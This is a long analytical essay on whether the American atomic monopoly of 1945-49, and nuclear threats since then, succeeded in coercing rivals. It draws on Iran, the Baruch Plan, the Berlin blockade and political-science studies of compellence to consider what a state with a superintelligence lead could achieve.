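Byrnes had worked against the idea before he left. According to a State Department record from October 1945, he told colleagues that he had begged Stimson not to recommend international consultation to the president. By then he had lost faith in the bomb as a diplomatic weapon.

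### Iran, and the ultimatum Truman remembered

The Soviet withdrawal from Iran in 1946 is the success that people most often credit to American pressure. British and Soviet troops had occupied Iran during the war under a treaty that obliged them to leave by 2 March 1946. The Soviet troops stayed in the north, where they protected a friendly government that Ja'far Pishevari had set up in the province of Azerbaijan. American diplomats delivered a note of protest in Moscow on 6 March. The Soviet troops had left by 4 May.

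In April 1952 Truman told reporters that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum: either the Soviets got out of Iran, or "we would put some more people in there". The transcript (Truman Library, 1952) shows that his memory was shaky, since he dated the ultimatum to 1945, before the Potsdam conference, until his press secretary questioned the date. Later that day a White House spokesman said that Truman had never sent a formal ultimatum, only the note of 6 March 1946. Thorpe (1978), in *Truman's Ultimatum to Stalin on the 1946 Azerbaijan Crisis*, calls the ultimatum a myth that Truman created and scholars passed on.

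Even in Truman's version, the threat was about soldiers and a fleet, and he credited its success to America still having "a mobilized army and navy at that time". His other example in the same press conference supports this explanation. In 1945 Yugoslav troops occupied the area around Trieste, in north-eastern Italy, and Truman sent ships and ordered in troops. These ordinary forces compelled Yugoslavia to withdraw. The White House gave the date of the withdrawal as 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test.

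Stalin gave his reasons for withdrawing Soviet troops from Iran in a letter of 8 May 1946, *Joseph V. Stalin to Ja'far Pishevari* (1946). If the troops stayed, he wrote, the British could justify keeping theirs in Egypt, Syria, Indonesia and Greece, and the Americans could stay in China, Iceland and Denmark. He did not mention the bomb. But he was writing to a client he had just abandoned, who had complained about it, so he was unlikely to admit that the Americans had frightened him.

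The timing suggests that Iran's own diplomacy mattered. Working from archives in Baku, Gasanly concludes that Stalin seems to have decided to withdraw right after talks in Moscow with Iran's prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, failed. On 14 March the head of Soviet Azerbaijan warned Pishevari that international developments might force the Soviets to leave. Qavam signed an oil agreement with Moscow in April, and Iran's parliament rejected it the following year. In December 1946 Iranian troops took back the province and the Soviets did nothing. A broken treaty, a complaint at the United Nations and the hope of oil explain much of the withdrawal without reference to the bomb.

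Turkey is a better case for American power. In August 1946 the Soviet government asked for a share in defending the straits that connect the Black Sea to the Mediterranean. Truman decided to resist, by force if necessary, and sent an aircraft carrier. The Soviets let the matter drop that autumn. The historian Eduard Mark argues that Stalin backed down because a spy in the British embassy in Washington had told him how ready the Americans were to fight. If so, Stalin believed a threat that Washington had not made in public. American planners assumed that any such war would include atomic bombs, so the monopoly was part of that threat, but nobody can say how large a part.

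### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry in every country. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the United Nations, added that the authority must be able to punish violators and that no country could use its veto to escape punishment. The Americans would stop making bombs and dispose of their stock once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied a few days later that countries should ban and destroy atomic bombs before setting up controls.

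Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme while America still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without knowing whether the Soviets were secretly building some. Each government wanted the other to go first. Just over two weeks after Baruch's speech, the Americans exploded a bomb over a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, which cast doubt on their sincerity.

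The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the nearest precedent for a leading state asking a rival to halt its AI programme, although it came with an offer rather than a threat. It is a weak test because the United States hardly tried to reach an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the plan's failure "overdetermined". The two powers had conflicting interests around the world, and their distrust of each other had been growing since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of international control.

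The UN commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further. On 25 December, Soviet physicists had started up their first reactor in Moscow.

### Czechoslovakia, 1948

In February 1948 most of the non-communist ministers in Czechoslovakia resigned, hoping to bring down the government. The communists took it over instead. The United States made no demand beforehand and no threat afterwards, though it joined Britain and France in condemning the takeover.

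The coup mostly affected American politics. Within weeks, Congress approved the Marshall Plan, the programme of aid to rebuild Western Europe, and it soon brought back the draft. Moody (1995) recounts in *Building a Strategic Air Force*, the official Air Force history, that the sense of crisis also made the Air Force hurry to finish its plans for an atomic war. But the monopoly did nothing for a friendly government in a country the Soviet Union dominated, and nobody in Washington seems to have expected it to.

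### Berlin and the ordinary bombers

The four victors had divided Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. On 18 June 1948 the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones, a step towards a separate West German state. The Soviets had no atomic bomb, but they then tried to coerce the United States and its allies by closing the roads, railways and canals to the western half of the city, where about two million people lived.

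Bevin wanted the Americans to send heavy bombers to Europe. He told the American ambassador on 26 June that they would not be especially useful militarily but would convince the Soviets that "we are in earnest". Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, also thought their main value was psychological. By 2 July more B-29s had reached Bavaria, and two more groups were preparing to go to England. According to the US European Command's *History of Bombers in Europe*, this was the first time the Air Force had stationed combat aircraft in another sovereign nation.

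A B-29 had destroyed Hiroshima, so newspaper readers could infer that these planes carried atomic bombs. But they were ordinary B-29s, without the modifications needed to carry them. The unit that could carry them stayed in New Mexico. The bombs were also in the United States, held by a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. On 21 July the defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked Truman to give the military custody of the bombs, and Truman refused. He had said that he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

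The Western powers supplied the city by air for almost a year. To stop the airlift, the Soviets would have had to shoot down unarmed transport planes and risk starting a war, and they never did. Stalin lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949. In return he got only a promise of another foreign ministers' conference, and the creation of a West German state went ahead.

The bombers may have helped, since fear of atomic war would have given the Soviets another reason not to shoot at the transports. But the monopoly had not stopped Stalin from imposing the blockade, and the bombers' arrival does not explain why he lifted it ten months later, after the airlift had got through the winter and a Western counter-blockade had hurt eastern Germany. Clay told Washington that if the Soviets went to war, it would be because they thought the time was right, and the currency would be their excuse.

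### How strong was the monopoly?

The Americans had surprisingly few bombs. These figures come from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993):

| Year | American atomic weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |

Few planes could deliver atomic bombs. In 1946 only one unit, the 509th Composite Group, could do so. By the Berlin crisis, Moody writes, the Air Force still had "scarcely more than one bomber group" equipped for atomic operations, and a group of B-29s had thirty or forty planes. According to a military-history wiki on Fandom, 65 modified B-29s had been built by the end of 1947, and another 80 were converted under a later programme.

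B-29s could not fly from the United States to Soviet cities and back without refuelling, so the planners needed airfields in England, Okinawa or perhaps Karachi. Six English fields seemed able to handle the planes. The Air Force also knew little about its targets, and a crash programme to prepare target folders began only at the end of 1947. Crews would have had to find their way by radar over unfamiliar and often snow-covered country, so the planners preferred cities, which were easier to find than factories.

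Some airmen still hoped that an atomic attack would knock the Soviet Union out of the war by itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, asked a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon to work out what it would really do. Harmon, Rice and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, reported in May 1949 on a plan to attack 70 target areas in about 30 days. They assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because the Joint Chiefs had given the question of delivery to another study. They expected the following:

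- The attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, though not permanently. Oil refining would suffer most.
- It could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million, out of 28 million in the target cities.
- It would not by itself make the Soviet Union capitulate or critically weaken its leaders' power over the people. Most Soviet citizens would resent the United States and become more willing to fight.
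- It would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Later on, fuel shortages would slow the army down.

Harmon's officers doubted that the bomb could make anyone surrender, but they thought it was the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet Union's ability to wage war. They also thought the advantages of using it early in a war would be "transcending". The Joint Chiefs agreed in general, but warned that the psychological conclusions were informed opinions on an "abstruse and controversial matter".

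The scepticism of Harmon's officers was reasonable. War with Germany had killed about 27 million Soviet citizens, ten times as many as the officers expected the atomic attack to kill, and the government had survived it. The officers were also assessing the arsenal of 1949, which was larger than that of 1947, when the United States had 13 bombs, fewer than one for every five of those 70 target areas.

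### How Stalin responded

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the fullest account of the Soviet side, the Stanford historian David Holloway argues that Stalin did not expect the Americans to attack soon. Stalin worried more that they would use the bomb to force concessions from him, so he took care never to look frightened. In September 1946 Stalin told the British journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to scare people with weak nerves and could not decide a war.

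His ministers kept this up in public. In November 1947 Molotov said that the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". Andrei Vyshinsky, who succeeded him as foreign minister, called the monopoly an illusion. The historian Michael Gordin argues in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the Soviets benefited from hinting at a bomb they didn't have, because the hint might deter an American attack. After the Soviet test in 1949 they benefited from keeping quiet, because the Americans might attack before the Soviets could build up a stockpile.

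Meanwhile, Stalin was spending enormous sums on a real bomb. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he set up a special committee to run the project under Lavrenty Beria, his secret police chief. The Americans and their partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, according to Gordin, and the resulting shortage slowed the Soviets. But Stalin could strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe, send prospectors across Central Asia and let his impoverished people go without. Soviet spies had also obtained a good deal of information from inside the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

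In the meantime, Stalin's ability to invade Western Europe also gave him an answer to the bomb. According to EUCOM's history, more than a million Soviet troops were in eastern Germany. Most Western troops had gone home, and Harmon's officers accepted that atomic bombs could not stop a rapid Soviet advance. Stalin's army could probably have reached Paris, though he could not strike American cities. This gave him some of what a second strike gives a nuclear state today, because he could have responded to an American attack on Moscow by overrunning America's allies.

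### Why Washington did not press harder

Few officials knew how weak the arsenal was. When David Lilienthal, the first head of the Atomic Energy Commission, reported to Truman on the stockpile in April 1947, he left the number of bombs out of the written report and told him aloud. Intelligence about the Soviet Union was scattered among agencies that could not or would not share it, Gordin writes, and the Americans had no agents there. In late 1945 Vannevar Bush, the government's chief scientific organiser during the war, called the handling of the bomb in foreign policy "thoroughly chaotic". Nobody was in a position to plan a careful campaign of coercion around the bomb, even if Truman had wanted one.

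The services were also competing with one another, as the Air Force wanted the main atomic role and the Navy wanted a share of it. Truman's advisers opposed giving the military custody of the bombs partly because they doubted the services could agree on how to use them. The budget director allowed the services a combined $14.4 billion for 1950.

Allies also limited the Americans. The atomic force could hardly reach its targets without foreign airfields, but one planner complained that using them "brings in the State Department and interminable negotiations. No good." The countries that owned the airfields were also the ones that would suffer if Stalin answered an atomic attack with an invasion.

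Truman found the weapon repugnant. According to Lilienthal's diary, he said at the July 1948 meeting about custody that it was used "to wipe out women and children and unarmed people" and that he could not treat it like rifles and cannon. But that September, with Berlin still under blockade, he told Forrestal that he prayed he would never again have to decide to use it, but would do so if necessary.

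Some people proposed using the monopoly before it ended. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would let no country outside its firm alliances have atomic weapons, and would destroy any such country's ability to make them. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. The United States did neither, and in April 1950 NSC-68, a major review of American strategy, rejected preventive war. NSC-68 argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and estimated that atomic bombing alone would not make the Kremlin capitulate.

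The most public proposals for preventive war came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that America should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and Truman rebuked him. A few days later the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic plants in a week if ordered to.

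One reason the idea came so late may be that most Americans overestimated how long the monopoly would last, and a government that expects years of monopoly has little reason to risk a war over it right away. In the autumn of 1945 Groves gave three forecasts within three months, and in the last he thought the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. In September 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet test. The test came eleven months later.

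### Did the monopoly fail, or did it deter?

The monopoly did not make Stalin give up anything he was determined to keep. Between 1945 and 1949 communists completed their control of Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, and Mao Zedong's communists were winning in China. The Soviet bomb programme went ahead at full speed. But not all of this should count as failed coercion, because the Americans threatened nobody with atomic attack over any of it. When they hinted at the bomb in London, they didn't make clear what would happen if Molotov refused, and Schelling thought coercion required the victim to understand that.

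The monopoly's real value may have been to deter an invasion of Western Europe, but Stalin respected American power as a whole, of which the bomb was only one part. He was certainly careful. He called off a landing on Hokkaido in August 1945 after Truman objected, withdrew from Iran, dropped his demand on Turkey and let the Berlin airlift through. In February 1948 the Yugoslav communist Milovan Djilas heard him order an end to the Greek communist uprising because the United States, "the most powerful state in the world", would never let its lines in the Mediterranean be cut. Stalin added that the Soviets had no navy, and in Djilas's account he did not mention the bomb at that point.

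We cannot know whether Stalin would have invaded Western Europe if the United States had not had the bomb. Historians have found no decision to invade that he abandoned because of it. He also had other reasons not to invade, since the Soviet Union was exhausted and he had seen how much the United States could produce in wartime. It is therefore plausible that the bomb deterred him, but this is unproved, as claims about deterrence usually are.

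Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin more cautious about using force, because he feared a war, and less willing to compromise, because he feared looking weak. This fits the episodes better than simply calling the monopoly a success or a failure. Stalin held back in Turkey and in the air over Berlin, where pressing on might have meant fighting, but he refused to compromise in negotiations, where refusal carried little risk of war.

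Supporters of a tougher policy could reply that the United States never properly tested its monopoly, and that more bombs or a bolder president would have succeeded. They are probably right about small demands. An American ultimatum to reopen the roads to Berlin might well have worked, since Stalin could have complied in a day and kept everything he had. He is much less likely to have stopped his bomb programme and admitted foreign inspectors. He saw a Soviet bomb as the answer to American threats, so a stronger threat would also have given him more reason to build one. Enforcing such a demand would have meant bombing the Soviet Union, losing much of Western Europe and, on Harmon's estimate, still facing a functioning Soviet government.

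A larger arsenal would have changed the military part of that calculation. The United States had 841 weapons by 1952, enough to do far more damage than Harmon's officers had considered. But by then the Soviets had tested bombs of their own, so the United States never had a monopoly and an arsenal that large at the same time.

### Which of these limits would superintelligence remove?

Superintelligence could end the shortage of weapons fairly quickly if the weapons were software, since a state can copy a cyberweapon as many times as it likes. Drones and missile interceptors would still have to be built in factories, so for its first months or years the leading state might be like America in 1947, with a monopoly that impresses everyone but few weapons it could use. If secrecy hides that weakness from rivals, it may also keep the leader's own diplomats from knowing what they can safely threaten.

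Delivery would also be less of a problem. A cyberattack needs no airfields in England, so the leader would have less need to consult its allies. AI could do much of the work of identifying targets, which the Air Force had barely begun in 1948, by searching satellite images and intercepted messages. The leader would still have to find anything a rival had physically hidden, such as missiles in tunnels, before attacking it.

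Truman was reluctant to use the bomb because of what it did to civilians. Superintelligence would not give a government the will to attack, but it might weaken this restraint by offering a way to disable an army without killing many people. Such an attack would be easier to order. If a ruler like Stalin had held the atomic monopoly, he would have lacked most of the restraints that held Truman back, because he answered to no electorate and had few scruples about mass killing.

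A rival's ability to take revenge on the leading state's friends, as Stalin could on Western Europe, is harder to remove. The leading state would have to neutralise the rival's nuclear weapons and also stop its ordinary forces from attacking those friends. Taiwan, South Korea and the Baltic states are all within reach of a nuclear-armed neighbour's army. The leading state would have to protect them from the moment it made its demand, since the rival would know its best chance to hurt them was at the start.

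Superintelligence would not remove the distrust that worried Stimson either. The Soviets distrusted American offers when the United States had 9 bombs and had demobilised most of its army. A rival would have much more reason to distrust a state that could do nearly anything to it, and would want its own superintelligence for the same reason Stalin wanted his own bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe point to a difference that favours the AI leader. A country gains little from further nuclear weapons once it has a secure second strike, so a late starter can catch up by reaching that point. They see no obvious plateau of this kind for AI. The Soviets needed only a modest number of working bombs to make the American lead much less useful, but a country that built its own superintelligence two years after the leader might find that the leader's was by then much better. Zaidi and Dafoe also note, however, that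 private companies are developing most AI, that much of the science is public and that newcomers face fewer barriers than with nuclear weapons. Groves could at least try to buy up the world's uranium, though that delayed the Soviets only for a while.

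## Have nuclear threats worked since 1949?

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American nuclear monopoly. But nuclear-armed states have since had dozens of disputes with countries that had no nuclear weapons, and these are the closest thing to repeated trials of a monopoly. Political scientists have compared them with other disputes to see whether the bomb helps its owner get its way. Few doubt that it deters attacks. They have argued for years about whether it also helps with compellence, and the statistical studies conflict, as Logan (2022) notes in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*.

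### Threats by countries that have the bomb

In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) compared nuclear-armed challengers with all others in Sechser's list of compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. They counted each pair of challenger and target separately, and called a threat successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. They had published an earlier version in 2013 as "Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail".

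| Pair | Threats that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Challenger has nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Challenger has none | 32% |
| Only the challenger has nuclear weapons | 16% |
| All other pairs | 33% |

There is only weak evidence that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, although the raw figures suggest they do. After adjusting for conventional strength, the stakes, past conflict and shows of force, Sechser and Fuhrmann predicted success rates of 29% for a nuclear challenger and 41% for a non-nuclear one, a gap that could be due to chance. They also tried counting warheads instead of recording only who had them, and treating a threat as successful even if the target complied only partially or there was a little fighting. Nuclear weapons did not appear to help under any of these measures.

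The chapter lists 44 threats by countries with the bomb against countries without it, of which seven (16%) succeeded. Three of the seven are a single ultimatum, counted once each for the United States, Britain and France, which made the Bosnian Serbs pull their heavy guns back from Sarajevo in 1994. The other targets that gave in were France in 1956, the Dominican Republic in 1961, Haiti in 1994 and Iraq in 1997. Of the successful threats, only the Soviet Union's against France hinted at nuclear attack. Some of the 37 failures involved modest demands. The United States could not make North Korea return the *Pueblo*, a captured spy ship, in 1968, or make Iran release the hostages in the American embassy in 1979.

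Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute the failures to the drawbacks of nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city but can't capture it, so the target need not fear that the challenger will use one to take what it wants. Using one would also bring sanctions and isolation, and would push other countries to arm themselves. A challenger would accept these consequences only when the stakes were very high, and its survival was not at stake in any of the failed threats. The target can work this out, so it doesn't believe the threat.

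### Superiority and the willingness to run risks

Matthew Kroenig of Georgetown University reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same journal issue. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) starts from brinkmanship, in which each side lets a crisis grow more dangerous until one can't stand the risk. He argues that a state with nuclear superiority would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore stand more risk.

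A simple calculation with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose that standing firm wins a prize worth V but brings a probability r of a nuclear war that costs D. Standing firm makes sense as long as

(1 − r)V − rD > 0, which means r < V ÷ (V + D)

If the prize is worth 10 to both sides, and one would lose 90 in a war and the other 190, the first can accept a risk of war of up to 10% and the second only 5%, so the second should back down sooner. But if they would lose 990 and 1,000, both limits are about 1%, and superiority gives almost no advantage. The argument is strongest when one side could come through a nuclear war fairly well. An AI that could stop most of a rival's missiles would reduce D, the leader's losses from war, and the leader could then take risks that no nuclear power has dared to take.

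Kroenig tested his theory on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, divided into 52 pairs, and found that the side with nuclear superiority was more likely to win. In a later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he reported that superior states were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, object that Kroenig entered each confrontation twice, as a victory for one side and a defeat for the other, which doubled the number of observations without adding information. He also compared the Soviet arsenal with Britain's or France's alone, leaving out the American weapons that protected both. His data count the Berlin crisis of 1961 as a Soviet victory over an alliance that had far more nuclear weapons, but these two choices turned it into four observations in favour of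 superiority. When Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for alliances, the effect of superiority disappeared.

On the academic blog *Duck of Minerva*, Kroenig called their results "bizarre" because the few significant ones implied that weak states coerce better than strong ones. He thought this contradicted 2,000 years of scholarship and alluded to Thucydides' line that the strong do what they can while the weak suffer what they must. A reader pointed out that the line comes from the story of Melos, a small island that Athens ordered to submit. The Melians refused despite Athens's greater power, and Athens killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

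Sechser and Fuhrmann's criticisms of the data seem stronger than Kroenig's, since a surprising result is not by itself a reason to throw out a dataset. Others have also found Kroenig's data fragile. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed his data and found that having weapons that could survive an attack mattered more than having a larger arsenal, though they warned against firm conclusions from so small a sample. If they are right, an AI lead would matter most when it made a rival's weapons vulnerable.

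### How one crisis can be both a victory and a failure

Much of the disagreement comes from what each scholar counts. *Winning with the Bomb* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) used the International Crisis Behavior dataset, as Kroenig did, and found that between 1945 and 2000 nuclear states were more likely to prevail over non-nuclear ones, and that these crises were shorter. This need not contradict the 16% figure, because a state can prevail in a crisis without anybody obeying it.

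About 85% of the crises in that dataset involve no coercive threat, according to an analysis that Sechser and Fuhrmann cite. In 1964, for example, American planes carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The dataset records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had made no demand of the Soviet Union. Studies of this kind may also count a crisis as won when the stronger side deterred an attack or won the war that followed a failed ultimatum, as the American-led coalition did against Iraq in 1991. These studies are good evidence that nuclear powers tend to come out ahead in crises, but they don't reliably show that other states comply with their demands.

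The 1961 Berlin crisis shows how much the outcome of a case depends on how researchers define success. The Soviet Union prevailed if success means gaining from the crisis, since the Wall went up and the West let it stand. But the Western powers kept their troops in Berlin despite the Soviet demand to withdraw them, so it failed if success means getting the other side to comply.

Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, add that nuclear crises work in several different ways, so it is unsurprising that results change with the choice of cases and statistical model. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that these crises turned on particular leaders and miscalculations and can't be treated as interchangeable data points. This is a good reason to be cautious about the percentages cited by both sides. It is less of a problem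 for the explanations behind them, such as the serious consequences a state would face for using a nuclear weapon, because historians can look for evidence of these in each case.

### Ten threats of nuclear attack

Both sides in that dispute measured whether a state had the bomb, not whether it threatened to use it. Downes and Glaser, in *Compelling with the Bomb*, a January 2024 draft, counted only cases in which a state demanded a change and threatened nuclear use, in words or by signals such as putting bombers on alert. They found ten such threats since 1945. Of the fifty or so threats by nuclear-armed states on Sechser's list, only six met this definition.

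| Year | Threat | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States to Japan | Surrender | Success |
| 1956 | Soviet Union to Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal area | They left, very likely for other reasons |
| 1958 | Soviet Union to the United States, Britain and France | Leave West Berlin | Failure |
| 1961 | Soviet Union to the United States, Britain and France | Leave West Berlin | Failure |
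| 1962 | United States to the Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Success, with concessions by both |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union to China | Resume border talks | Failure |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union to China | Resume border talks | Success |
| October 1969 | United States to the Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Failure |
| 1973 | United States to Egypt | Drop a request for American and Soviet troops | Egypt dropped it, very likely for other reasons |
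| 2001–02 | India to Pakistan | Stop supporting cross-border terrorism | Failure after brief concessions |

Downes and Glaser report a 30% success rate, based on three successes in ten threats. Without the Japan case, which predates 1949, the count is two in nine. Even if these threats were a random sample of a larger group, three in ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. So the figure supports little more than the claim that nuclear compellence sometimes works but usually doesn't.

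The definition also leaves out some famous threats. Downes and Glaser class President Trump's 2017 warnings to North Korea as deterrence, and they found no good evidence that anyone delivered the American threats to China that President Eisenhower later said had ended the Korean War.

Downes and Glaser focus less on how often threats succeed than on how each one came about. Most disputes begin small, and at every stage the side that cares less or is in the weaker position can drop out. By the time anyone mentions nuclear weapons, the remaining states are determined and fairly evenly matched, and both have long since taken the size of the arsenals into account. The outcome then depends on how convincingly each signals its determination during the crisis.

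The Soviet threats to China in 1969 are their main example. In March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island, even though the Soviet arsenal was far larger than China's. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, but Mao ignored them because he did not think Moscow cared enough about the border to go to war. In August, Soviet diplomats began asking other governments, including the American one, how they would react to a nuclear strike on China. The head of the CIA told reporters about this, and Chinese leaders began evacuating cities and mobilising troops. It took half a year and a believable prospect of nuclear war to get China to agree to unconditional talks, on 7 October. China conceded nothing at the talks, so Sechser and Fuhrmann call this a "feeble" success.

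Downes and Glaser expect a large nuclear advantage to help when a threat comes as a surprise. Japan did not know in 1945 that the atomic bomb existed, so it had not been able to consider the bomb before going to war. In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev expected to finish installing his missiles in Cuba before the Americans noticed them, so he had not prepared for a nuclear crisis. But the American success in Cuba was complicated. Khrushchev decided to remove the missiles before he heard that American forces had gone to their second-highest alert, because he feared that an invasion of Cuba would lead to nuclear war. Kennedy, who also feared nuclear war, promised not to invade and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

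The version published in June 2026, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, keeps the distinction between the two routes. It suggests that an AI leader would do best with a capability its rival had not expected. A rival that had followed the leader's progress for years and chosen to resist anyway would be harder to compel, since it would already have accounted for the leader's advantage.

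### The threats nobody had to make

Like Sechser's figures for ordinary threats, these counts all leave out governments that gave in before anyone threatened them, so the states in the data may be unusually stubborn. Fanlo and Sukin (2023), in *The Disadvantage of Nuclear Superiority*, find support for this idea in data on nuclear crises. Nuclear superiority is associated with victory when the two arsenals are similar in size, but the link weakens as the gap grows. Fanlo and Sukin's explanation is that a far weaker state will give in before a crisis starts unless giving in would threaten its existence, so the weaker states that do enter crises are the ones with the most to lose by backing down.

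Downes and Glaser doubt there are many such hidden successes. A target has good reason to wait, because the threat may never come and the target can still yield if it does. They also argue that a concession large enough to justify a nuclear threat would be easy to see, and they know of none. This is convincing for large concessions but less so for small ones, since a government that quietly drops a plan for a new base may leave no evidence of why.

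Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for the problem with a model that estimates both the chance that a state makes a threat and the chance that the threat succeeds. Nuclear states still did no better than other states, and they were no more likely to make threats. However, a statistical correction can't recover concessions that nobody recorded. If Fanlo and Sukin are right, rivals of a state with an AI monopoly might often comply early with moderate demands but put up the fiercest resistance to demands that would end their independence.

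### Fighting a country that has the bomb

Of the targets in the table of ten threats, only Japan had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally or patron. France in 1956 had American protection, and North Vietnam and Egypt had Soviet support. Japan is therefore the only explicit test of nuclear compellence against a country on its own. Japan surrendered, though historians still dispute how much the bomb contributed.

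There is much more evidence on non-nuclear states that knowingly fought nuclear ones. In late 1950 China sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers to fight the Americans in Korea, although the United States had atomic weapons and China had none. President Truman said publicly that he was considering using the bomb, but he did not say what China had to do to avoid it, and his government quickly retracted the statement. The Chinese drove the Americans and their allies out of North Korea. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, although Israel probably had nuclear weapons by then. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Britain had to send a fleet to take them back.

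In *Tempting Fate*, a study of why non-nuclear states confront nuclear ones, Avey (2019) finds that the non-nuclear states' leaders considered the risk of a nuclear strike. They judged that it would do the attacker serious harm and achieve little, and they tried to keep it that way. His cases are China's confrontations with the United States in the 1950s, Egypt's wars with Israel, Saddam Hussein's Iraq, and the Soviet Union before its first test. In 1973, for example, Egypt limited its plan to crossing the Suez Canal and holding a strip of the Sinai desert, rather than marching on Tel Aviv. States also tried to make nuclear use less attractive by finding powerful friends, appealing to world opinion and, in Iraq's case, keeping chemical weapons in reserve.

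Avey also argues that a weak army can make it safer for a non-nuclear state to confront a nuclear one. A strong army might threaten the nuclear state's survival and give it a reason to use the bomb, while a weak one can fight a limited war with little risk of that.

These countries could defy a nuclear power because they could tell roughly what would provoke a nuclear attack and stop short of it. A rival of the first superintelligent state might do the same, stalling inspectors or hiding computers while avoiding anything that looked like an attack. But this strategy depends on the stronger state being reluctant to use its best weapon. If it could use that weapon in small disputes with little downside, there might be no safe level of defiance.

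### Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 also set a nuclear power against a country without nuclear weapons. Ukraine had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for promises, including Russia's, to respect its borders. As the invasion began, Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history, and three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. In September 2022 he annexed four Ukrainian regions, promised to defend Russian territory by every means available and said he was not bluffing.

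Six weeks later Ukraine took back Kherson, the capital of one of those regions. In August 2024 its army invaded the Russian region of Kursk. In June 2025 its security service hid attack drones in cargo trucks and launched them at Russian air bases. The planes there included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, part of the arsenal that was supposed to frighten Ukraine. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) treats the raid as a sign that nuclear powers are losing some of their protection against conventional attack. In more than four years of war, Russia has not used a nuclear weapon and Ukraine has not submitted.

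Most of the Russian threats were aimed at Ukraine's supporters and were meant to deter. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs' index of the nuclear statements and the responses to them up to June 2023 is 257 pages long, according to Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century*. He describes some commentators who think Russian bluffs kept the West from helping Ukraine win, and others who fear that too little caution could lead to nuclear war. The threats probably had some effect. NATO governments refused to send troops to fight, and hesitated for months over tanks and long-range missiles before supplying them. This fits Schelling's view that deterring is easier than compelling, since Russia got some restraint from Ukraine's supporters but very little obedience from Ukraine.

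The war does not show that an explicit nuclear ultimatum to Kyiv would have failed. Downes and Glaser warned in their draft that Putin might issue one if he were losing badly, and that it might win limited concessions, because by then he would have a great deal at stake. Ukraine also received weapons and intelligence from much richer countries, and Russia had to consider how NATO would respond to a nuclear attack. The rival of a state with an AI monopoly might have backers too, but none of them could match that state's AI.

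### A weapon without the bomb's drawbacks

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Scholars call the norm behind this restraint the nuclear taboo, though they disagree about how much of the restraint is moral. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review of this research, describes one explanation based on fear of nuclear retaliation and another based on moral limits. Fear of the target's own nuclear weapons can't explain why Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina, or why the United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using them. Some combination of moral limits, fear of the target's allies, the expected outcry and the bomb's lack of military usefulness must explain those cases. Downes and Glaser doubt that the norm would hold if a state's vital interests were at stake, and note that governments have chosen to kill civilians when desperate to win a major war.

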